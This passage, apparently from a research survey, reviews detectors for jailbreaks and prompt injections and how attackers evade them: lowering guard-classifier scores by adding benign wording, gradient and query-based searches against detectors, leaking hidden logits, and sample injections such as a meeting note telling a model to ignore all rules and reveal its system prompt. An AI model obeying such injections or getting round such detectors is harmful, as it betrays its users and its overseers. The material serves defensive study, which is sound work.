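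On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak safety training, and say that SENTRY is useful only for models that have learned to refuse. On Falcon 3, the jailbreaks never worked, so the researchers could not properly test the detector. On the distilled DeepSeek R1, at least half of the jailbreaks scored 0.81, probably because this reasoning model began every response with the same words. The researchers did not test any large or proprietary models.

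They also assumed that attackers do not optimise prompts against the score, and suggested combining it with other signals in case they do. Such an attack could work by making its chosen opening more probable. Because the weights add up to 1, the score can never exceed the highest surprisal among the ten tokens. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of at least 0.95, the score is at most 0.051, far below the threshold on every model in the study. The attack can therefore look more harmless, as with first-token confidence, and the importance weights do not prevent this.

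### Entropy over meanings and over layers

Two other studies from 2026 use entropy without reading the response. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. To compute it, the software generates several responses to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten responses refuse and three comply, the entropy is 0.61. It is 0 whether all ten comply or all ten refuse, so plain semantic entropy cannot distinguish a jailbreak that always works from one that never does.

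In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adjust the entropy to account for safety. To avoid generating several responses for each new prompt, they train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the adjusted entropy from the model's internal state before the response begins. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.989 and used about a hundredth of the computation of methods that generate many responses. This result comes from one small model and concerns only jailbreaks.

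Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measure entropy as the model processes the prompt. A language model has a series of layers, and each layer passes the next one a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Normally only the last layer's hidden state is converted into a probability distribution over the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's hidden state, which gives a rough prediction from partway through the computation. The researchers compute the entropy of that prediction at every position in the prompt and look for a trend.

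Suppose the entropy at five successive positions is 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. It falls in three of the four steps, so its downward trend score is 0.75. Reversing the order leaves the average at 3.7 but lowers the trend score to 0.25. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the trend score had an average AUC of 0.941 at about two thirds of the model's depth. On Gemma 7B the figure was 0.759, and entropy tended to rise on harmful prompts instead of falling. Average entropy was less consistent, with AUCs between 0.617 and 0.889 in the one comparison that included it.

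The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, so the test mainly compared harmful requests with ordinary conversation. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary conversation with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUC fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, meaning the method tended to rank the harmless prompts as more harmful. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. They leave two tests to future work: attacks designed with the detector in mind, and comparisons against simple features such as prompt length. They present the method as a way to study models, not as a finished detector.

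### Holding the response until the check ends

SENTRY's score is available only after the model has generated ten tokens. Gupta and Tembey point out that a score based on response tokens cannot stop generation before it begins, and can only support monitoring or delayed intervention. How much the delay matters depends on what the software does with the tokens in the meantime.

A chatbot usually displays each token as soon as the model produces it. To stop the user from seeing a harmful answer, it would have to hold back the first ten tokens until the score is ready. At 50 tokens a second, this would delay the answer by a fifth of a second, which few users would notice. Waiting to check the whole text of a 1,000-token answer would delay it by 20 seconds.

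With an agent, the danger is the tool call. The model only writes the call as text, and a separate program carries it out. That program must wait for the detector's score, even if the model finishes writing the call first. If the call sends an email, for example, and the program runs it before the score arrives, the detector can only record the attack.

The check must also cover the right tokens. An agent may write a sentence about its plan before it calls a tool, so the first ten tokens may not include the recipient or the attachment. The software could score every stretch of ten tokens until the call is complete, but each stretch adds another chance of a false alarm, as each window of a long document does. It would also have to repeat this at every step of the task, because a harmful tool result can arrive late.

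### PIShield

PIShield can act before the response begins, because it reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token. It passes this list of numbers, $r$, from one layer to a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{injection}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot r + b)}}$$

Zou and colleagues trained one probe for each layer on 10,000 clean prompts and 10,000 with injections, then kept the probe that was most accurate on a separate set of prompts. Probes on middle layers worked best. Zou and colleagues suspect that early layers hold mostly simple features such as syntax, while late layers specialise in predicting the next token and may lose information about where an instruction came from.

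PIShield was tested with eight kinds of injection attack on five collections of tasks, none of which had been used to train it. It flagged at most 1% of the clean prompts in any collection and missed at most 0.7% of the injections on average. A perplexity filter flagged 48% of the clean prompts in the same tests and missed 84% of the injections in two of the collections.

These injections, like those in the training set, generally came at the end of the data, close to the token that PIShield reads, so the results may not carry over to an injected sentence buried in a long document. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that a similar probe transferred poorly between collections that differ more. Its average AUC was between 0.87 and 0.99 when they trained and tested it on the same collection, but fell to 0.58 when they tested it on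 a different one. Their probe read the last layer, which Zou and colleagues had found less suitable, so this result does not show how well PIShield would transfer.

Zou and colleagues also tested an attack with full access to the model and the probe. The attack searched for text that would both lower the probe's estimate and make the model produce the attacker's response. PIShield missed at most 3% of these injections in any collection. Zou and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict, because text that pushes the model towards the attacker's response also makes the injection easier to detect.

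This is better evidence than exists for most detectors, but the search ran for only 100 steps. In Candogan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GCG took up to about 300 steps to succeed, even with no detector to evade. A search this short may miss an input that both succeeds as an attack and evades the detector, even if one exists.

### Attention Tracker

Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A model has hundreds of attention heads, and each distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that just before the response, certain heads put most of their weight on the user's instruction if the data is clean, but shift it to the injected instruction if there is one. They call this the distraction effect, and found that it was stronger for types of attack that succeed more often.

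Attention Tracker averages the attention on the user's instruction over these heads. The published code calculates it as a share of the attention on the instruction and data together:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction}) + A(\text{data})}$$

If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the instruction and 0.2 to the data, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses these values, the focus falls to 0.25. The detector flags an input when the average focus is below a threshold.

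To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences and added a crude injection to a copy of each. They kept only the heads whose focus differed far more between the two versions than within each version. They call the method training-free because it needs no collection of real attacks, and report that the same heads work across datasets.

Kawasaki and Lee tested that claim on five models and found that it held only in part. Attention Tracker had an average AUC of 0.97 on a collection of short injections. On tasks from AgentDojo, where the injection sits inside the long, structured output of a tool, the average was 0.57, although that test used only 51 examples. In the one model they examined for this, about 42% of the heads did the opposite on those tasks, paying more attention to the user's instruction when there was an injection. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards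 such heads.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore gave each head its own weight, positive or negative. This raised the AUC on AgentDojo to 0.94, but only when they learned the weights from other AgentDojo examples. With weights learned from another collection, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.65. So an operator would need examples of injections from the agent's own environment.

Reading attention weights can also require much more memory. The model computes attention anyway, but fast implementations do not return the weights. With a 2,048-token prompt, Kawasaki and Lee found that peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes when the software kept the weights. They expect that storing only the last token's weights would use less memory.

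### Whether an injection is present and whether it worked

PIShield learns to recognise that a prompt contains an injection, while Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the untrusted text as it begins to respond. Gupta and Tembey show that this difference matters by comparing five methods that read internal signals on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They tested each model with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls, all of which placed external content after a trusted task.

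The other three methods were the Jacobian lens, a role probe and an exposure probe. The role probe measures how closely the hidden states of untrusted text resemble those of a system prompt. The exposure probe is trained on records of agent runs to detect when the latest tool result contains an injection.

Gupta and Tembey counted an attack as successful only if the model materially did what the injected text asked. Quoting the instruction, warning about it or refusing it did not count. A separate language model judged the responses and classed 800 attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma as successful. The table gives the AUC for each group of attacks against the same controls.

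| Method | Qwen, failed | Qwen, successful | Gemma, failed | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |
| Role probe | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |

PIShield had an AUC of 0.793 over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, and Attention Tracker had 0.794. But PIShield was much better at detecting the attacks that failed, and Attention Tracker was much better at detecting those that succeeded.

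Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a probe and the model can both easily recognise a blatant injection, and the model can then reject it. One failed attack, placed in meeting notes, bluntly told the model to ignore all rules and reveal the system prompt. One successful attack was worded as an internal note in a support ticket and asked for administrators' login details. The note resembles an ordinary part of the ticket, so a presence detector has less to find. To obey the note, however, the model must use information from it, and Attention Tracker measures this use more directly.

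Other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite support the distinction. In *BASIS* (2026), Qin and colleagues trained a probe that detected injections with an AUC of 1.000 on six models. That probe's score had an AUC of only 0.707 for telling successful attacks from failed ones, while a probe trained on the outcome had 0.953. Dong and colleagues (2026), who developed the exposure probe, examined 634 steps at which the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk in its own text but took no defensive action.

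A detector that mainly catches failed injections is still useful, because a failed injection shows that someone is attacking the system, and the attacker may try again with different wording.

The high figures for Attention Tracker come from favourable conditions. The prompts clearly separated the user's task from the external content, whereas Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo tests used long tool outputs and did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt the methods to a common format and trained PIShield's probe on 680 pairs of prompts instead of the original 20,000 examples. They caution that successful and failed attacks may differ in length, source or wording, so a score that distinguishes them may not be measuring the injection's influence. They do not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, which an operator would need to set a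 threshold.

The study also does not show that any of the five methods resists a detection-aware attack. Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with versions that worked, but they chose these versions only by how the model responded. The simulated attackers never saw a detector's score or optimised against one. Attention Tracker used only 19 attention heads on Qwen and 12 on Gemma, and an attacker with access to the model could search for an injection that keeps those heads attending to the user's instruction while the model follows the injected one. The study did not test whether such injections exist or how hard they are to find.

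## Classifiers that report an injection probability

A company that uses a model through an API can't read the model's attention weights or hidden states, but it can install a guard classifier, which needs only the text. The classifier outputs a number that looks like the probability of an injection.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Most of these classifiers start from a small language model such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, which reads a whole text at once and converts it into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. The developer adds a final layer that turns these numbers into two logits, one for "safe" and one for "injection". The developer then trains the model on labelled examples of both. With only two labels, the softmax function depends on a single difference:

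$$p(\text{injection}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{inj}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* describes one such classifier, a version of DeBERTa trained on several collections of injections and normal prompts. It is fast enough to check every message. Using software that speeds up the model, Protect AI measured about 8 milliseconds per check on a server with a GPU and about 104 milliseconds on one without.

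### A language model as judge

In the other common design, a general-purpose LLM is asked to answer yes or no to whether a text is an injection. The software compares the logits of the two words at the first position of the answer, as Hu and colleagues did with LlamaGuard, and converts the difference into a probability with the formula above. If "yes" has a logit of 1.0 and "no" has 3.2, the score is 0.10. The LLM would answer "no", but an operator who sets the threshold at 0.05 can still flag the text.

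The formula ignores every token except "yes" and "no". If the judge is about to begin an explanation, the score may compare two words that are both very improbable at that point.

The judge's verdicts also depend heavily on how the operator words the question. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the question and tested each on a mix of about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless texts.

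| Version of the question | Injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security analyst version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from one benchmark, so it would be useless for an email assistant. A fifth version asked the judge to reason first, but on the attacks the judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

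Fomin used only the judge's written verdict, so each version had one fixed trade-off between misses and false alarms. Reading the probability of "yes" would let an operator adjust each version's threshold, though Fomin did not test this.

Another weakness of a judge, which a small classifier mostly lacks, is that it follows instructions, and the text it assesses may contain some. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the judge may itself be open to injection.

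### Scoring each token

Zhong and colleagues built a detector called Rennervate that labels each token of the retrieved text instead of giving the whole text one score. For each token, a small network takes as input how strongly the first 32 tokens of the LLM's response attend to it, and outputs two logits, one for "clean" and one for "injected". These logits are separate from the ones the LLM uses to choose its next token.

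Labels for single tokens contain many errors, so Rennervate replaces each token's logits $\omega_i$ with an average over five neighbouring positions:

$$\hat\omega_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=i-2}^{i+2}\omega_j$$

The classifier averages the clean and injected logits over nearby tokens, then labels each token according to the larger average. Suppose the injected logit minus the clean logit is −4, −4, 6, −4 and −4 at five successive tokens. The average at the middle token is −2, so that token is labelled clean despite its high value. Inside a real injection, the differences might be 3, 3, −2, 3 and 3. The average is then 2, so the middle token is labelled injected, like its neighbours.

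Rennervate flags the whole text if it contains a run of more than five injected tokens. It can also delete the flagged tokens so the assistant can finish the user's task. A very short instruction may not produce a long enough run.

On 10,000 test texts, half of which contained injections, Rennervate classified 97.9% to 99.6% correctly, depending on which of five LLMs supplied the attention weights. It flagged at most 2.4% of the harmless texts. Protect AI's classifier flagged about as many harmless texts (2.5%) but missed 46.5% of the injections.

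The smoothing mattered most on unfamiliar data. When Zhong and colleagues removed it in tests on one LLM, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on texts like those used in training and by up to 8.9 points on other tasks. Even with smoothing, Rennervate missed 35.3% of the injections in one unfamiliar combination of tasks on Llama 3.

Zhong and colleagues also attacked Llama 2 with a version of GCG that tried to make the detector label every token clean. At most 5% of these attacks worked after Rennervate deleted what it flagged. On Llama 3, they used another LLM to rewrite the injection repeatedly. This attack worked 19% of the time with Rennervate and 94% without it. Both attacks had fixed search budgets, so these rates do not show how well Rennervate would withstand a longer search.

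### How products present the score

LLM Guard, Protect AI's open-source toolkit, runs the company's classifier and returns a risk score and a flag for whether the text passed. Protect AI's example uses a threshold of 0.5. With two classes, the logits are equal at that probability, so the software picks the more probable label. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* lists the toolkit and its models as archived, with a last release in May 2025, so the classifier will not be updated for newer attacks unless someone else retrains it.

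Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* uses a second LLM to score the prompt and, by default, rejects it if the score is above 0.8. In both products, a high score means a likely injection.

Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to websites and applications, gives lower scores to requests that are more likely to contain an injection. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a score from 1 to 99, where 1 to 19 means a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 to 99 a low one. An operator might block requests that score below 20 and run an extra check on those that score from 20 to 39. Raising the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, whereas raising it in LLM Guard has the opposite effect.

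According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, not that the prompt is especially safe. A rule that blocks scores below 20 lets these requests through, so the operator has to decide separately what to do with them. The score covers only the prompt in the incoming request. If an application later fetches a document that contains an injection, the document may never receive a score.

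Cloudflare advises operators to begin with a rule that only logs requests, for example those scoring below 40, and to start blocking once they have reviewed the log and adjusted the threshold. The log helps operators find false alarms, but it omits attacks that scored 40 or more. Operators have to discover those another way, perhaps through the damage they cause.

### Why 0.99 is not a 99% chance of an attack

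A two-class score of 0.99 means that the injection logit exceeds the safe logit by about 4.6. The score is also the probability of an attack if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 99% of texts with that score are attacks. The softmax function does not ensure calibration.

Training can also push the scores towards 0 and 1. It usually works by reducing the surprisal of the correct label, which is 0.01 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.99 and 0.0001 when the probability is 0.9999. More training can therefore reduce the total surprisal by widening the gap between the logits, even after the classifier gets every training example right.

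A developer can correct this by dividing the logits by a temperature, chosen so that the scores match the actual frequencies in a labelled sample. The correction holds for texts that resemble the sample. To see what can change, let $\pi$ be the share of attacks among all texts. Among texts with a score of $s$, the share of attacks is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, p(s \mid \text{attack})}{\pi\, p(s \mid \text{attack}) + (1-\pi)\, p(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

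Here $p(s \mid \text{attack})$ is how often attacks get the score $s$, and $p(s \mid \text{harmless})$ is how often harmless texts do. If half the texts in the sample were attacks but only one in 1,000 is in practice, a text with a calibrated score of 0.99 has about a 9% chance of being an attack, even if nothing else has changed.

The attacker controls $p(s \mid \text{attack})$, which matters most for low scores. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 attacks in the sample scored about 0.01, as did 9,900 harmless texts. Attacks made up 1% of the texts with that score, so the classifier was calibrated there. Attackers then reword their messages until half of 10,000 new attacks score about 0.01. If the harmless texts stay the same, attacks now make up 5,000 of the 14,900 texts with that score, or 34%, but the classifier still reports 0.01. The operator could recalibrate it on the new attacks, but the attackers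 could then change their wording again.

The same score can also mean different things on different datasets, even when no attacker has adapted to the classifier. Fomin tested linear probes, which, like PIShield, compute a probability from an LLM's hidden states. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. One of the 0.01 datasets consisted almost entirely of attacks, so flagging nearly everything works well there. Even so, an operator could not safely reuse a threshold from one dataset on another.

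### How ordinary wording moves the score

The final layer of a classifier adds up weighted features of the text, so evidence for "safe" can outweigh evidence for "injection" even if the malicious instruction remains. Suppose an email with an injection has an injection logit of 2.5 and a safe logit of 0.5. The attacker adds three things common in harmless business mail, and each raises the safe logit.

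| Text | Injection logit | Safe logit | Injection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection alone | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| With a normal greeting | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| With an order reference as well | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.57 |
| With a company signature as well | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first three versions and passes the fourth, although all four contain the same instruction. The numbers are invented, and in a real classifier the effect of a phrase depends on the rest of the text. But the classifier cannot distinguish a greeting written out of politeness from one added to lower the score.

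The same arithmetic produces false alarms. Words that were common in the training attacks raise a message's injection logit even when the message is harmless.

### Words that trigger false alarms

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured this effect on five guard classifiers. They tested 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks, then removed those words and tested the prompts again.

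| Classifier | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Every prompt in the test was harmless, so every flag was a mistake. The three words accounted for more than half of the mistakes by Protect AI's classifier and most of those by Prompt Guard 2. They made almost no difference to the Deepset classifier, which flagged nearly every prompt.

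Li and colleagues also report much larger effects, such as an increase of 49.4 percentage points for Lakera Guard. That figure compares prompts containing attack words with a separate collection of about 4,000 ordinary prompts, so the two groups differ in more than those words. When the same prompts are compared with and without the words, the difference for Lakera Guard is about 11 points. The paper's abstract attributes increases of up to 50% to a single word, although each prompt in the test contained three.

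Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the training data. Many of its attacks follow obvious patterns, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and few harmless examples contain the same words. A classifier can therefore label almost every training text correctly by recognising these words, without representing the writer's intent. They suggest adding harmless texts that look like attacks, but did not test how this would affect detection.

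LLM judges raised fewer false alarms on the same 113 prompts. When Li and colleagues asked two models whether each prompt was an injection, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 7.1% of them and Mistral 7B flagged 2.7%. The test included no attacks, so these low rates may only mean that the models rarely flag anything. In Fomin's experiments, asking the similar Llama 3.1 8B a plain question also produced few false alarms, but it caught only 11% of indirect injections.

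### Results on unfamiliar datasets

A classifier may also learn to recognise where a text came from. Fomin collected about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, many of which contained only attacks or only harmless texts. If all the company emails in the training data are harmless, a classifier can label them correctly by learning what a company email looks like, without learning to detect attacks.

The usual test does not reveal this, because it splits each dataset into a training part and a test part. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. On the other three LLMs, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

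Some of the loss came from false alarms. A probe trained partly on emails from the energy company Enron flagged 0.8% of other, harmless Enron emails, while a probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same hidden states as the probe, so the probe could have used this information too. But removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets hardly changed the AUC of another version of the probe, so he does not claim that dataset-specific shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets did not close the gap.

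Fomin tested ready-made text classifiers on the same collection. Deepset's caught more than 99.9% of the indirect injections but flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts. Protect AI's caught 8.0% of the injections and flagged 4.2% of the harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and flagged 0.4%. At the same false positive rate as Prompt Guard 2, Fomin's own probe caught only 20.5% of the indirect injections, although he ranks it above Prompt Guard 2 on these injections in his summary.

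Three of these studies tested Protect AI's classifier, and their results suggest that its score does not measure malicious intent. It flagged 53.5% of Zhong and colleagues' injections, 8.0% of Fomin's, and 53.9% of Li and colleagues' harmless prompts containing attack words. The difference in detection rates between the two sets of injections probably has to do with wording. Many of Zhong and colleagues' attacks contained an explicit command for the model to ignore its instructions or a false claim that the first task was finished.

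These tests used fixed sets of attacks that had not been adapted to the classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to four detectors and gave the attacker the detectors' scores as feedback. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

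## What the attacker knows and can learn from the scores

The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests saw the detector's score after every attempt. Someone who hides an instruction in an invoice email usually can't even see whether the detector blocked the message. How hard it is to find an injection that works and gets past the detector depends largely on how much feedback the attacker gets.

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and see either the scores or only the decisions.

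### What each kind of access gives a search

An attacker with full access to the model and the detector can compute gradients. Gradients are only a rough guide for text, but one computation estimates the effect of every possible single-token replacement. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is 600,000 estimates, so the attacker has to test only the replacements that look best.

An attacker who sees only scores can tell whether a change to an injection helped, but only by trying it. Suppose a detector blocks scores of 0.5 or higher, and three versions of an injection score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.64. The detector blocks all three, but the attacker can see from the scores that the third came closest to passing, which the decisions alone would not reveal.

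*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that gives a probability for each possible answer to questions the developer has set. One question was whether an assistant should finish the user's task or take the action that an indirect injection asked for. Jev chose the attacker's action in at most 1% of cases, but the injections raised its average probability for that action by 0.064. The researchers could not tell whether this means that Jev is easier to sway or only that its probabilities move more when they are close to zero. Either way, an attacker could use the probabilities to refine an injection, whereas the choices would give almost no guidance.

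Scores also let an attacker build a copy of the detector and run the search on the copy, with gradients. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, works out how much this detour costs. The paper concerns detectors that judge where an image came from, but the argument applies to any score. Suppose the copy's score never differs from the real one by more than $\varepsilon$. The best input may look worse on the copy by up to $\varepsilon$, and the input the attacker picks may do worse on the real detector by up to $\varepsilon$. If an imperfect search loses another $\alpha$ on average, the attack's average result is within

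$$2\varepsilon + \alpha$$

of what full access would achieve. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, the attacker gives up at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Yao's experiments, on a simple detector built on a public image model, 2,048 queries produced a copy whose scores were off by less than one ten-millionth.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report an automated jailbreak search that needs only one bit of information per attempt, whether the classifier flagged it. The search succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, both deployed commercially.

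Li, Huang and colleagues compared feedback that included probabilities with feedback limited to decisions, using plainly harmful requests rather than injections. A short search got 5 of 50 blocked requests past Jev with probabilities and 4 of 50 with decisions alone. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, it succeeded on 11 with probabilities and 14 with decisions alone. On Jev, successful searches took a median of four queries with probabilities and six without. Fifty requests are too few to rule out a moderate effect on success, and the search could only combine phrases from a small fixed list, which limits how much the probabilities could help.

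An attacker who gets no feedback has to develop the injection against a similar system and hope that it transfers. This is unreliable. For example, Free Jailbreak Detection easily caught GCG suffixes transferred from Llama 2 to Vicuna. Transfer can also work in only one direction. When Yao attacked an image detector through a copy built on a different kind of image model, 45 of 117 AI-generated images passed as real, but none of 122 real images passed as AI-generated.

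### Rehearsing an indirect injection

The sender of the invoice email seems to be in this last position. The victim's assistant may never reply, and the sender can't tell a blocked message from an ignored one. But the sender can often test messages on the same detector elsewhere. Li, Huang and colleagues treat it as the realistic default that the attacker knows the questions put to Jev, because the vendor publishes a recommended list. Their strongest attacker also buys access to Jev and tests messages in private. At the vendor's price of \$0.042 per million input tokens, the whole search cost about \$0.05 and took 200 seconds. The same search against GPT-6 Astra took 1,600 seconds, so a detector's speed, which appeals to operators, also helps attackers who test messages on it.

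Many of the detectors described so far are free to obtain. Anyone can download GPT-2 or Protect AI's classifier, and NVIDIA publishes the thresholds of its two rules. If the operator keeps these defaults, an attacker has full access to the detector before sending the victim anything.

The attacker may still not know the rest of the input. A filter that scores only the retrieved email gives the same score on the attacker's computer as on the victim's, because the attacker wrote the whole text. A detector that reads the assistant's own token probabilities is harder to test against in advance, since its score also depends on the system prompt and on what the employee asked. The attacker can guess both and look for wording that passes with a wide range of guesses, but the score in the real attack may differ from every score seen in testing.

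### Information that a hidden score still leaks

Many model APIs let developers encourage or suppress particular words with a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to one token's logit. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) pointed out that this setting can expose probabilities the API does not return.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, describe the leak for an interface that also returns the log-probability of the most likely token. Call that token's probability $p_{\text{top}}$ and the probability of some other token $p$. The smallest bias $\beta$ that makes the model choose the other token equals the gap between the two logits, which is also the gap between the two log-probabilities. Therefore

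$$\ln p = \ln p_{\text{top}} - \beta$$

Each query shows whether a trial bias was large enough, so it can halve the range that could contain $\beta$. Finding $\beta$ to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes $O(\log 1/\varepsilon)$ queries. If $\beta$ lies between 0 and 100, 17 queries determine it to within 0.001, and ten more reduce the error about a thousandfold.

After researchers disclosed an attack based on this combination, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The same paper shows that a user can still recover the logits from the model's choice of token alone, but this takes more calls. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), recovering the whole distribution takes 20,000 calls if the interface returns five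 log-probabilities at a time and an estimated 800,000 if it returns none. The second figure allows only eight calls per token. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values would take about 27 calls per token at the precision the paper assumes, so the true total is probably closer to 2.7 million.

An attacker would need much less than the whole distribution to imitate a detector. If an API returns the log-probability of the most likely token, a single call reveals the plain first-token confidence. The attacker needs an account with access to the same model to make that call, and injecting an email doesn't provide one. These leaks also concern the logits of the model behind the API, not those of a separate guard classifier.

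Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic they cannot reveal a number added to every logit. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and this may leak the added number. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) compares logits of 30 and 28 with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. The two pairs produce identical probabilities, but a suitable bias makes the model choose a different token in each case, because the rounding becomes coarser at 32. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, an attacker can recover two logits exactly from at most 52 token choices. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias removed this leak in Chen and Gong's tests, but it does not hide the differences between logits, which a probability-based detector uses.

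An attacker can also use the log-probabilities of a response to recover a hidden prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it recovered 51.1% of the test prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method that used log-probabilities. A method that sees only the text of responses recovered 21.1%, so withholding the probabilities would reduce the leak but not stop it. On Llama 3, the new method recovered 32.6%. Such an attack could expose part of a detector such as Free Jailbreak Detection, which adds an instruction to the prompt and whose developers suggest keeping the method secret.

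### A staged test of two firewalls

Studies of leaks show what an attacker could find out, but not how much that knowledge helps. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It tests two defences that use an LLM to clean each tool result before the agent reads it. PromptArmor looks for injected text and removes it, while the paper's own Sanitizer rewrites the result without the injection. Neither computes a probability score, but both face the same kind of attacker as a detector.

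The test used the Slack tasks in AgentDojo and had three stages, with each later stage applied only where the earlier ones had failed. The first stage used the benchmark's existing attacks. The second used injections that rely on deception instead of recognisable commands. The third used an LLM that knew the defence and revised its injections in response to feedback.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total |
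|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Both defences blocked most or all of the first-stage attacks. PromptArmor's published attack success rate across all of AgentDojo was 0.47%. In this test, nearly all of the damage came from the second stage, when the attacker still knew nothing about the defence, so keeping PromptArmor's design secret could have prevented at most 3.5 of the 75.5 points.

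Knowledge mattered more against the Sanitizer, where the third and last stage raised the attacker's total success rate from 12.5% to 30%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the Sanitizer failed to a non-trivial extent only at that stage, but the 12.5% reached by the second stage is also non-trivial. The third stage combined knowledge of the defence with feedback and repeated revision, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

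An operator could not have used the uncertainty in the Sanitizer's own token probabilities to detect the attacks. On the same set of tasks, its output had an average entropy of 0.318 for clean tool results and 0.321 for results with injections. Average perplexity was 1.221 for clean results and 1.215 for those with injections. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take these values as a sign that the Sanitizer works with confidence.

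### Withholding, rounding and randomising

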